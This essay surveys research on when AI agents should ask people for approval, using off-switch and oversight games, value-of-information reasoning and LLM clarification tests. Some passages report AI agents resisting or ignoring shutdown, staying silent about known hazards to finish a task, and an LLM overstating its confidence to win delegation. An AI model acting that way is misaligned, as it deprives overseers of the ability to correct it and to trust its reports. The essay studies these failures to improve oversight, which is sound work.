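The problem is hard because the human's and the AI's policies must be chosen together. Once the human's answers are fixed, the AI can quickly work out its own best policy. But if she has 40 possible observations, there are about a trillion possible sets of answers to try. If she ignores what the AI's requests reveal, her answers follow from her own knowledge and the problem becomes easy.

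Teams faced this problem long before AI assistants. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) credits Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) with showing that one-round decisions are computationally hard for two teammates who share no information. Sharing everything removes that difficulty. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a channel that makes all observations public turns longer tasks into problems with a central decision-maker.

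A particular office may be able to compute its best policy on an ordinary computer, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Agreeing on a policy may be the bigger obstacle. The game with two numbers has two best joint policies. In one, the AI acts when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2, and the person agrees only if her own number is 1. The other swaps the roles of 1 and 2. Each earns 3/4. If the AI follows one and she follows the other, they earn 0, which is less than the 1/2 they would get if the AI always acted without asking. An agent's rule for asking is therefore of limited use if the user has to guess it.

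### What this means for design

The AI should ask for confirmation when the person's knowledge can improve the decision. In the File Deletion Game, that means asking about modern code, where her answer shows whether the result would be a gain of 5 points or a loss of 5. A fixed level of automation would treat both kinds of code the same way and score at least three quarters of a point less than asking selectively.

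The content of the request also matters. If the agent can report the relevant findings briefly, the developer can keep the decision and still benefit from what the agent knows. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops a similar design, in which the person always makes the decision and the system learns which information to show her. For the invoices, the agent could write that the software no longer uses the folder and that nobody can restore it after deletion. The developer would combine this with what she knows about the audit. If the agent only asked "Proceed?", she would have to guess what it had found.

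Counting requests is a poor way to measure how much say people have. An agent might ask less after its user has learned more about her own system, and this could be an improvement. A designer also should not keep an agent ignorant in the hope that it will ask more. The examples prove only that these effects can happen, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often they occur outside constructed cases.

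The result doesn't justify letting an agent disable its off switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model of oversight over many steps, summarizes the finding as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. But in the game behind the result, running a script without a prompt and disabling the switch are the same move. In a real product, the developer can let her agent run legacy code without approval and still have a stop button that works while the code is running. The game can't include such a button because it has only one round, and nothing happens between the decision and the outcome.

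The AI's freedom to act also depends on its having the payoffs right. If running legacy code on a 2.0 system lost more than 3 points instead of 1, the AI should not run legacy code and should ask only about modern code. An agent that underestimated this loss would keep running legacy code without asking, so the person would miss a chance to catch the error. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff may leave out part of what the person cares about, so the highest-scoring policy isn't necessarily the one she would want. Longer interactions bring further problems. For example, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes reasons an AI might ignore a shutdown command.

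One reply is to stop making deference depend on the expected payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate goals in strict order of priority: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that such an AI always asks in a version of the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game with messages, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes, so the odd effects of information on deference disappear.

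How well always asking works depends on what the AI tells the human. In the File Deletion Game, the AI would earn 1 point if it asked without naming the code and 2 if it named the code, compared with 7/4 for asking selectively. Nayebi's truthfulness rule penalises only false statements, so the AI could satisfy it by saying nothing about the code, but the task goal, though ranked last, still gives it a reason to name the code. Because waiting outranks the task, the AI would keep asking even if each request lost the team more than 1.5 points. At that level, the team would do better if the AI never asked.

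Obedience does not guarantee a good result either. Nayebi shows that an AI can accept every correction and still do harm on average, and proves a benefit only under extra conditions, chiefly that the person stops the AI whenever she has reason to expect that stopping is better. That is hard to do when reviewing the fortieth request of the day. A strict order of priorities seems right for the off switch itself, because a wrong decision to keep running could leave people with no chance to make another. For routine approvals, there is a stronger case for having the AI ask selectively.

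*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that AI agents that would each defer when working alone may stop deferring when they work together. If the values of their actions add up, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, but they may not if the actions interact in other ways. For example, two clean-up agents might each delete a different copy of the same file. Either deletion would be harmless alone, but together they leave no copy. The person in this model knows the true value of every action, so the problem doesn't come from private information on the AI's side. A company running many agents could face this problem and the private-information problem at once.

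The assumption that requests carry no penalty is the least realistic one for everyday work. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps private information on both sides but adds penalties for asking and for oversight. Whether a request is worth making then depends on how the person interprets it.

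## What does a request for approval tell the person who receives it?

A person who receives an approval request learns which action the AI proposes to take. If the AI asks only in certain cases, she can also infer that this is one of them. In the File Deletion Game, drawing that inference didn't change her answers. In Tong's oversight game, published in July 2026, whether she draws it can determine the outcome. An AI that knows an action is dangerous, and whose goals match hers exactly, may go ahead without asking because it expects her not to recognize the request as a warning.

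### The moves

Tong takes the moves from *The Oversight Game*. Each round starts with a proposed action. The AI can play, which means carrying out the action, or ask. The person can trust the AI or oversee it, but her choice matters only if the AI asks. If she trusts it, the action goes ahead. If she oversees it, she examines the action and may stop it. *The Oversight Game* deliberately gives her no power to override an AI that plays, in order to study what would lead an AI to ask when nobody can force it to.

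The AI and the person choose at the same moment, because people can't watch every decision as it happens. In effect, the person decides in advance how she will treat any request for approval.

Both the person and the AI see the situation and the proposed action. Only the person knows what each outcome is worth to her, and only the AI knows how likely each outcome is. Their shared payoff is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, so neither can calculate it alone. The team loses some of this payoff whenever the AI asks, and more if the person then examines the action.

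Tong's main results concern a small version of the game in which the action is either hazardous or safe. The person either wants to stop the action if it is hazardous or is content for it to go ahead either way. She can only accept or reject the action, like a supervisor without the technical knowledge to correct it.

### The warehouse robot

A warehouse robot is about to fetch a load from a shelf. It has inspected the shelf and knows whether its grasp is hazardous, meaning likely to topple the stack or drop the load. The operator hasn't seen the shelf. Suppose she is careful and would want to stop a hazardous grasp. A request deducts 100 points, and the example sets the oversight cost at zero.

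| What happens | Hazardous grasp | Safe grasp |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes ahead without asking | −840 | +430 |
| The robot asks and she approves | −940 | +330 |
| The robot asks and she stops it | −100 | −100 |

Before the inspection, the chance of a hazard is 0.30. If the operator infers nothing from a request, she judges the grasp by that figure alone. She expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 points from letting it go ahead, so she would approve. The robot can predict this, and asking about a hazardous grasp would only increase the loss from 840 to 940 points. It therefore doesn't ask, and the load usually falls.

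Now suppose that the robot and the operator both take a request to mean danger. The robot asks only when the grasp is hazardous, so a request raises the operator's estimate of the hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grasp. The team then earns an average of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 100 = 271 points instead of 49, a gain of 222. An operator who would have approved anyway loses an average of 0.30 × 100 = 30 points because of the requests. If the robot assigns equal probability to the two kinds of operator, the team's expected gain is (222 − 30)/2 = 96 points.

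The robot has the same knowledge, goal and button in both versions, and only the operator's interpretation of the request differs. The request is credible only in the second version, and Tong attributes the loss in the first to the request's lack of credibility.

### Two thresholds

What happens depends on the probability b that the robot assigns to the operator being careful and the prior probability q that the grasp is hazardous.

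With credible requests, the robot asks only about hazardous grasps. Each request costs 100 points and saves 840 with probability b. Asking therefore pays when

b × 840 > 100, or b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

This condition doesn't depend on the chance of a hazard. If only one grasp in a thousand were hazardous, the robot would make one request per thousand grasps, and that request would still be worth making. The arrangement is less valuable when hazards are rare, but the robot should still ask in the same situations.

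For an operator who reads nothing into a request, the chance of a hazard decides everything. She reviews the grasp, and stops it, only if she expects a loss from letting it go ahead:

(1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 < 0, or q > 430/1270 ≈ 0.34.

An oversight cost raises both thresholds. If examining the grasp took 40 points' worth of effort, asking would be worthwhile above 100/800 = 0.125, and she would review only above 470/1270 ≈ 0.37. The harder a request is to check, the more danger an operator of this kind will accept without review.

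When b is below 0.12, the robot should not ask under either reading. When b is above 0.12 and q is above 0.34, both readings lead to the same actions. The operator is worried enough to stop any grasp the robot asks about, and the robot knows this, so it asks only about hazardous ones. In the remaining region, where b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34, the harm happens even though the robot knows about the danger and stopping would help. The warehouse, with its 30% chance of a hazard, is just inside this region.

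At the edge of the region, a slightly higher risk can improve the team's results, because the operator starts listening to the robot, which alone has inspected the shelves. If the chance of a hazard rose from 30% to 35%, a careful operator who infers nothing from requests would start to review them, and the robot would start to ask. They would then average 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5 points, about five times their average at 30%.

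This suggests that a careful operator could adopt a simple rule of stopping whatever the robot asks about, regardless of what she believes about the shelves. She wouldn't need to infer anything. As long as the robot knew her rule, it would have no reason to ask about a safe grasp, and the team would earn as much as it would with credible requests. An approval prompt that treats no answer as a refusal partly implements this rule.

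### Would a sensible person ignore a request?

The silent arrangement is stable because the operator has no reason to prepare for requests that never come, and the robot has no reason to make requests that she will approve without checking. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Economists had found the same problem in ordinary conversation. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the listener treats everything she hears as meaningless, so the speaker might as well babble. They find this absurd when the two share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In their example, a job applicant knows whether she has high or low ability and would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, so she tells the employer the truth and the employer believes her. If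 she wanted the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from her claim. The listener can believe a claim if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and a robot that shares the operator's payoff meets that condition.

The robot's request is also more persuasive than talk, because asking about a safe grasp would leave at most 330 points instead of 430. Only a robot that faced a hazard could gain by asking. An operator who received an unexpected request could therefore work out that something was wrong, even if nobody had explained the requests to her.

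Tong did not test whether people reason this way, and experiments on other games suggest that they may not. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) proposes that people correctly predict how often others take an action but underestimate how much it depends on what the others know. This model fitted a broad range of experiments better than the standard theory did. An operator who knows how often the robot asks, but doesn't connect its requests with the state of the shelf, would make the same mistake.

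The mistake seems to depend on when people have to decide. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment in which between 50% and 80% of participants chose badly, depending on the feedback they received. Participants had difficulty learning from events they had to imagine, but not from events that had happened.

Cohen and Li (2022) turned this difference into a theory in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*. They illustrate it with a trade that happens only if both players accept. The second player can't tell whether the trade would gain her 3 points or lose her 1. The first player knows, and since her gain is his loss, he accepts only when she would lose. She should therefore refuse. The theory predicts that she will accept if they decide at the same time, and people in laboratories do often trade in games like this.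 If she sees him accept first, the theory predicts that she will realise what his acceptance means and refuse.

A user can approve actions in advance with a standing rule, such as "always allow this command", or answer each request as it arrives. If she writes a standing rule, she has to imagine the requests it will cover, and she may well overlook what she could have learned from them. She is better placed to notice this information when the request is in front of her. The simultaneous choice in Tong's game therefore fits standing rules better than ordinary prompts, where the user can think again once the request arrives.

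An experiment with image classification suggests that people infer something from being asked to decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people classified images that a model had passed on to them instead of deciding itself. They got 60.4% right when they could see that the model had deferred, a small improvement on the 57.4% they got right when they couldn't. The researchers suspect that participants took the deferral as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder.

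### Learning to heed requests

An operator who ignores the meaning of requests at first may learn it over time. Tong considers a robot that proposes the same kind of grasp at the same kind of shelf in every round, where the grasp is either always hazardous or always safe. Stopping one grasp doesn't shut the robot down for good. Only the two sides' beliefs carry over between rounds, so a stack toppled in one round doesn't block the aisle in the next. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out accidents with lasting effects, which people most want to prevent.

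The operator can learn from bad outcomes. In the warehouse, a hazardous grasp goes wrong 90% of the time and a safe one never topples or drops anything, so she knows there is a hazard after a single accident. When there is one, she needs 1.1 grasps on average to find out. But she can be misled if the first hazardous grasp happens to succeed, because her estimate of the probability of a hazard then falls from 30% to about 4%.

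Learning takes much longer when safe actions sometimes go wrong too. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds before she starts to review requests lies between

L/η and (L + M)/η.

L is how far her belief has to move, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a hazard to the probability of no hazard). η is the average evidence that one round provides when the action is hazardous, and M is the most evidence that a single outcome can add.

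Suppose, for example, that hazardous grasps go wrong 20% of the time and safe ones 10%, with the same average payoffs as before, and that the operator initially thinks a hazard is only 5% likely. Then L is about 2.27, η about 0.044 and M about 0.69. She would need between 51 and 67 rounds on average, and in each of them the robot would carry out a grasp that it knows is hazardous. The robot would also learn nothing about what she would want to stop, because she never stops anything in that time.

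The robot can instead accept a loss on a request now so that the operator acts on later ones. Tong assumes that she still answers the first request from her old belief and learns what it means only afterwards. The first grasp therefore goes ahead, and the team loses an extra 100 points. From the second round on, a careful operator stops the grasp each time the robot asks.

Let γ be the weight of a point in the next round compared with a point now. A robot that asks in every round pays 100 points each time and saves 840 × b each time except the first. It does better than a robot that never asks if

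γ × b × 840 > 100.

This is the earlier threshold for b, divided by γ. When γ is 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13, a small increase to account for the one-round wait.

But never asking is a weak baseline. Tong leaves open how early requests compare with waiting for the operator to learn from accidents. In the warehouse, waiting is slightly better. Even if the robot is sure that the operator is careful and counts future points in full, asking early saves only about 82 points on average, less than the 100 points deducted for the request, because the first grasp usually goes wrong and she learns the same thing from it. In the slower example, an early request prevents 50 or more hazardous grasps and saves many times more points than it loses. Early requests are most useful for hazards that show up rarely or late, such as a coding agent's habit of leaving a security hole that no one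 exploits for months.

Under either method, the operator loses or at least risks the first load because she doesn't understand the first request when she sees it. It is better to tell her in advance what conditions make the robot ask than to let her find out for herself.

### How selective should an agent be?

If the robot asked about every grasp, a request would not change the operator's estimate of 30%. She would approve every request, and the team would lose 100 points each time without any benefit. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or make them rare and therefore informative.

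Rare requests are informative only if the agent picks the right cases. A robot that asked about a random one in a hundred grasps would rarely interrupt anyone, but its requests would carry no information. Tong's robot picks perfectly because it knows for certain whether the grasp is hazardous. A real robot would sometimes ask about a safe grasp by mistake. To see how many of these false alarms it could raise before the arrangement stops working, suppose that the robot asks about every hazardous grasp and some safe ones, and that it is equally likely to work for either kind of operator.

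| Chance that a grasp is hazardous | Asking stops paying when the robot asks about more than this share of safe grasps | A careful operator should approve every request above this share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 84% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% |

When hazards are common, the robot's requests help even if it raises many false alarms. When one grasp in a hundred is hazardous, false alarms on just over 1% of safe grasps make the requests a net loss. At slightly over 2%, even a careful operator who understands the robot perfectly is right to approve all its requests, because about two in three concern safe grasps and stopping those would lose more than it saved. Most steps an office agent takes are harmless, so the bottom row is probably closest to everyday use.

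These figures assume an operator who reasons correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that real people may also develop approval fatigue. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models how repeated false alarms make people less willing to obey an evacuation order. The strength of this effect in practice is disputed, and *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models trust in flood warnings, notes that many studies regard the effect as a myth.

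Some direct evidence suggests that people take a selective AI more seriously, although it concerns advice, not approval requests. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI's help. Some had an AI that always gave advice. The others learned that theirs would advise only when its input seemed useful, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, those with the selective AI switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with the one that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

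The AI in this experiment withheld its advice at random, so its silence carried no information and its advice was no better than what the other group received. The researchers attribute the experts' response to relief at having fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. If they are right, confident users may give more weight to an agent that seldom interrupts them, even when it interrupts at the wrong times. A designer who cut the number of requests and saw users heed them more would still have to check that the agent was asking about the right things.

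### When the agent gains by going ahead

Tong's operator can believe the robot's request for approval because the robot loses whenever she does. An agent with a different payoff might keep quiet about a hazard to finish the job.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a case of this kind, in which an agent reports how confident it is and a user decides whether to give it the task. She can do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee whether or not it succeeds. If the task is worth 10 points, her effort counts as 6 and the fee is 2, she should delegate only if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success. The agent's only reason not to overstate its confidence is that it could lose her trust, and with it later fees.

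Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user believed that all agents of this kind were honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. An agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty, so it would. Sometimes an agent does better to understate its confidence, because if the user then keeps the task, she never sees the agent fail.

The researchers also put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a wrong report couldn't come from misjudging its chances. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that its reports lost the user 68% of what she could have gained from delegating. She could recover less than a third of that loss by allowing for the exaggeration, because the reports didn't distinguish well enough between the tasks the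 model could do and those it couldn't.

An agent that asks for approval could distort its requests in the same way. The warehouse operator relies on the robot's silence as much as its requests, since she takes silence to mean that the grasp is safe. If its training rewarded finished tasks, the robot would have a reason to stay silent about hazards too, and she could not tell the difference until something fell. A company can guard against this with a standing "ask" rule, such as one that covers every deletion. The requests would then no longer depend on the agent's motives, but the user could infer from a request only that the agent wants to delete something.

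## When is a question worth its cost?

An "ask" rule for every deletion would protect the developer's invoices, but it would also interrupt her about empty folders and temporary files. An agent that shares her payoff can be more selective by weighing what her answer might change against the burden of interrupting her. Decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison, chiefly Raiffa and Schlaifer in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

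### The value of an answer

The agent starts with the action that looks best given what it knows now, counting "do nothing" as an action. Call the expected payoff of that action V(now). Then it considers a question. For each possible answer, it updates its beliefs and finds the action that would then look best. The average payoff of those actions, weighted by the probability of each answer, is V(after). The value of information is the difference:

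VoI = V(after) − V(now).

A question's net gain is its value of information (VoI) minus c, the sum of its asking cost and oversight cost in points. The agent should ask the question with the largest net gain, update its beliefs, and repeat. Once no question has a positive net gain, it should take the action that looks best.

For the invoices, V(now) was 4.5 and V(after) was 9.5, so the answer is worth 5 points and the question costs 4. Once the agent has read the log and thinks there is a 24% chance that somebody needs the folder, V(now) is 0, because the agent would leave the folder alone. V(after) is 0.76 × 10 = 7.6, so the answer is worth 7.6 points.

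An answer is worth nothing if it can't change what the agent does. Suppose the agent could also ask which of two compression formats the developer prefers for her log files. It thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, and both would serve her equally well. Her answer would remove one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a coin flip. Her answer about the invoices would remove only 0.29 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure what it would be. An agent that picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, called information gain, would therefore ask about the format.

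Researchers still use information gain to value questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores clarifying questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, to steer agents away from safe, generic ones. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) instead values a hidden fact by the regret of not knowing it, which is how much worse the agent's plan could turn out without that fact. Its test, Ask2Decide, also includes hidden facts that don't change the best plan, as a control.

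### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to office software. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

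Suppose that creating an appointment is worth 10 points if the user wants it and loses 20 if she doesn't, perhaps because it sends out invitations. Doing nothing is worth 0, and a perfectly reliable answer costs 1. If p is the probability that she wants the appointment, the three options are worth:

- Acting: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- Asking: 10p − 1
- Doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.10, and better than acting when p is below 0.95. If asking deducts 4 points, it is the best choice only when p is between 0.40 and 0.80. The two thresholds meet at a deduction of about 6.7 points, above which asking is never the best choice.

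An answer is most valuable at p = 2/3, where acting and doing nothing are equally good, although the assistant is most uncertain at p = 1/2. The assistant is equally uncertain at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, but an answer is worth 2 points at 0.2 and 4 points at 0.8, because a wrong appointment does more damage than a missing one. If asking cost 3 points, the assistant should ask at 0.8 but not at 0.2.

The range also depends on the stakes, on whether the user can undo the action, and on how reliable her answers are:

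| Case | Ask when p is between | Asking never pays above a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer, cost 1 | 0.10 and 0.95 | 6.7 |
| Perfect answer, cost 4 | 0.40 and 0.80 | 6.7 |
| Gains and losses ten times larger, cost 1 | 0.01 and 0.995 | 67 |
| Undo limits the loss to 2 points, cost 1 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 1.7 |
| One answer in ten is wrong, cost 1 | 0.27 and 0.89 | 5.3 |

An assistant that is 97% sure should act in the first case but ask in the third, so no single confidence threshold suits both.

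An easy undo lowers only the upper threshold. The assistant can now act at even odds, because the loss from a mistake is little more than the loss from asking. This depends on the user noticing the mistake. If she notices only half of the unwanted appointments, the average loss from each is 11 points, and the upper threshold goes back up to 0.91.

Wrong answers narrow the range of p for which asking is worthwhile, and they raise its lower end more than they reduce its upper end. When p is low, most errors are a mistaken "yes" to an unwanted appointment, which loses 20 points, while at high p most are a mistaken "no", which gives up 10. If more than about 42% of answers are wrong, asking is never worth the 1 point it uses.

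Horvitz also let the payoffs depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be more confident before it acts. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so LookOut should need less confidence to act. Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when unsure. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the most relevant week and let the user choose.

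A less drastic action can remove the need for a question. Suppose the coding agent could move the invoices to an archive instead of deleting them. This gains 8 points if nobody needs them and loses 2 if somebody does, because that person has to find them in the archive. With a 5% chance that somebody needs them, archiving is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.5 points on average. An answer would still raise the average to 9.5, but that now adds only 2 points and asking loses 4, so the agent should archive the invoices without asking.

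### Tests on language models

Horvitz trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 emails to recognise a single goal. A general-purpose agent faces requests of every kind, so *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, with no extra training, to estimate what the user wants. The model lists a few questions, each with a small set of possible answers, such as yes or no. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, then re-estimates those probabilities for each answer she might give. The method uses these probabilities to calculate the value of each question, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best question if the result is positive.

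The researchers compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop asking, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best ones in the comparison.

The researchers used four tasks. In the first, worth 1 point, the model identified one of 100 animals. In the second, worth 10 points, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases. In the third, it was given five of a user's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights she would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online based on requests that they had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt".

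With Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two guessing games gave these combined scores, which add up ten animal games and one diagnosis:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
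| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The rule did best at the three lower costs without any tuning, but lost at the two higher ones. In the last row it scored below zero, which suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but its lead was not always clear. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the guessing games, well above the 11.49 of the best confidence threshold. But asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored 14.40. When the cost is so low, an agent loses little by asking too many questions. At a cost of 0.05, asking that many scored only 6.00, while their method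 scored 9.07.

Two games show why stakes matter. After nine questions, the model was 90% confident that a patient had irritable bowel syndrome. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there and been wrong. The agent using the value-of-information rule kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points, and after 13 questions it reached the right answer, constipation. In the animal game, where a correct answer was worth only one point, the model was 55% confident after eight questions that the animal was an alpaca. The agent using the value-of-information rule stopped there and was right, while the agent with the threshold continued to question 17.

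### When the user can correct the agent

In these tests, the agent's answer ended the conversation, but in practice a user can often correct a wrong answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents a method called REVOIR that handles both situations. If the action is final, acting is worth its expected payoff minus its cost. If the user can correct it, acting is worth that amount plus what the agent expects to gain by trying again after a correction, minus the user's effort in correcting it. Asking is worth what the agent expects to achieve after the user answers, minus the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer. The agent asks only if asking is worth more than acting.

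The first test used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model simulated a user who had one particular meaning in mind, and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the largest allowance for conversation, REVOIR needed less input from the user when it knew its answer could be corrected. It asked 5.6 questions on average when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, a total of 3.9. Its score stayed about the same, at 0.55 and 0.56. For a version that maximised information gain instead, the total rose from 9.1 to 10.2 when corrections were allowed, with scores of 0.54 and 0.56.

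The answers improved modestly. The same model scored 0.49 without asking questions and 0.62 when it was given the correct answer. On this test, the main benefit was asking fewer questions for answers of similar quality.

The second test showed a larger gain. An agent prepared meals in a simulated house for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR was given examples of some users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of other users'. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

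Increasing a model's reasoning effort did not replace this calculation. Reasoning models asked fewer questions as their effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to compose an answer rather than to work out what the user meant.

The exception to REVOIR's advantage was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which, when allowed to reason, did better by answering directly than any method that asked questions. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, but a user who wants a fact may well prefer a short list to a question. An agent that must either delete a folder or keep it can't cover every interpretation this way.

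To check the simulated user, the researchers also had people read transcripts and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected. Six of the answers they would have accepted looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had supposedly meant. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than simulated ones do, which would make acting first and waiting for corrections riskier than the simulation suggests.

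### Several agents and one person

So far, the cost of a question has been a fixed number. It becomes harder to define when one developer runs several agents, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent needs one missing piece of information to finish its task. In each period, it can search the records for that information or work on other parts of the task. It can also send the developer a question, and withdraw it if it finds the answer first. The developer is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

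Searching the records and waiting for an answer both delay the work, and a question also interrupts the person and takes her time. Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is there, and that each search would then find it half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next has a 21% chance, and after four failures, the next has a 4% chance, so at some point it makes more sense to ask than to search again.

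One might expect an agent with other work to do to put off asking. The model shows that the opposite can be true. Suppose that each period of delay costs 1 point, notifying the person costs 1, her answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. She is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, and one search settles whether it is. The expected total costs are then:

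| The agent's other work | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search for the answer before asking the person. If it has other work, it should ask at once, because the answer may arrive while it is working, whereas a search would take time away from that work. If the person is unavailable, the agent should search anyway and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This plan is still better, even though it raises the probability that she has to answer a question from 50% to 75%. As in the File Deletion Game, the number of requests is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

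An agent also can't tell from its own task alone whether the person should answer its question first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent, but its missing information is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its information probably isn't there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer the question about A first. If there is also a task C, which is the least urgent but which only she can resolve, she should answer the question about B first and let A's agent search the records. That agent will probably find the answer itself, which leaves her free for C.

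The best plan becomes too hard to compute exactly as tasks are added, so the researchers approximate it by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. They call this the price of shared attention. If two agents can do nothing but wait for the person, the price is what the less urgent task loses per period of delay, multiplied by the average wait for her next free period. For example, suppose one task loses 4 points per period and the other loses 1. If she is free half the time, the average wait is 2 periods, so the price is 1 × 2 = 2 points.

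In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 0.07% more than the optimum. Always asking cost 31% more, and always searching once before asking cost 43% more. A version that treated each agent as if it were the only one that could ask the person cost 1.2% more. With so few tasks, most of the benefit therefore came from weighing searches against questions rather than from coordinating the agents. Coordination helped more as tasks were added, and it reduced the cost by 12% with 48 tasks.

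The researchers also tested the method on language-model agents that each had to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination reduced the number of questions per set of four tasks from 4.0 to 3.0 and cut costs by 11% on average. The saving varied widely and the test covered only ten sets of tasks, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9%. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, coordination saved nothing.

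The model assumes that agents never act on a guess and that every answer is correct. It therefore leaves out the choice between asking now and repairing a mistake later, which REVOIR studies. No method here covers both.

### Where do the numbers come from?

A small error in the agent's probability estimate can change whether it asks. In the invoice example, an answer is worth 100 points times the chance that somebody needs the folder, as long as the agent would otherwise delete it. If asking has a total cost of 4 points, the agent should ask when that chance is above 4%. An agent that estimates 3% when the true chance is 5% will delete the folder without asking.

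A model is well calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases. They checked only the probability that a model gave to its most likely candidate. That check is informative about guessing games, but it doesn't show whether a model can distinguish a 3% risk from a 5% risk, as the invoice decision requires.

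The agent may also fail to think of the right possibility. In the ambiguous-question test, REVOIR had a model list five things the user might mean and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted the conversation. If an audit isn't on the list, asking about one appears to have no value. Milli and colleagues found the same problem of missing features in obedient robots. The user could still mention the audit when answering a later question, but only if the agent has some other reason to ask one.

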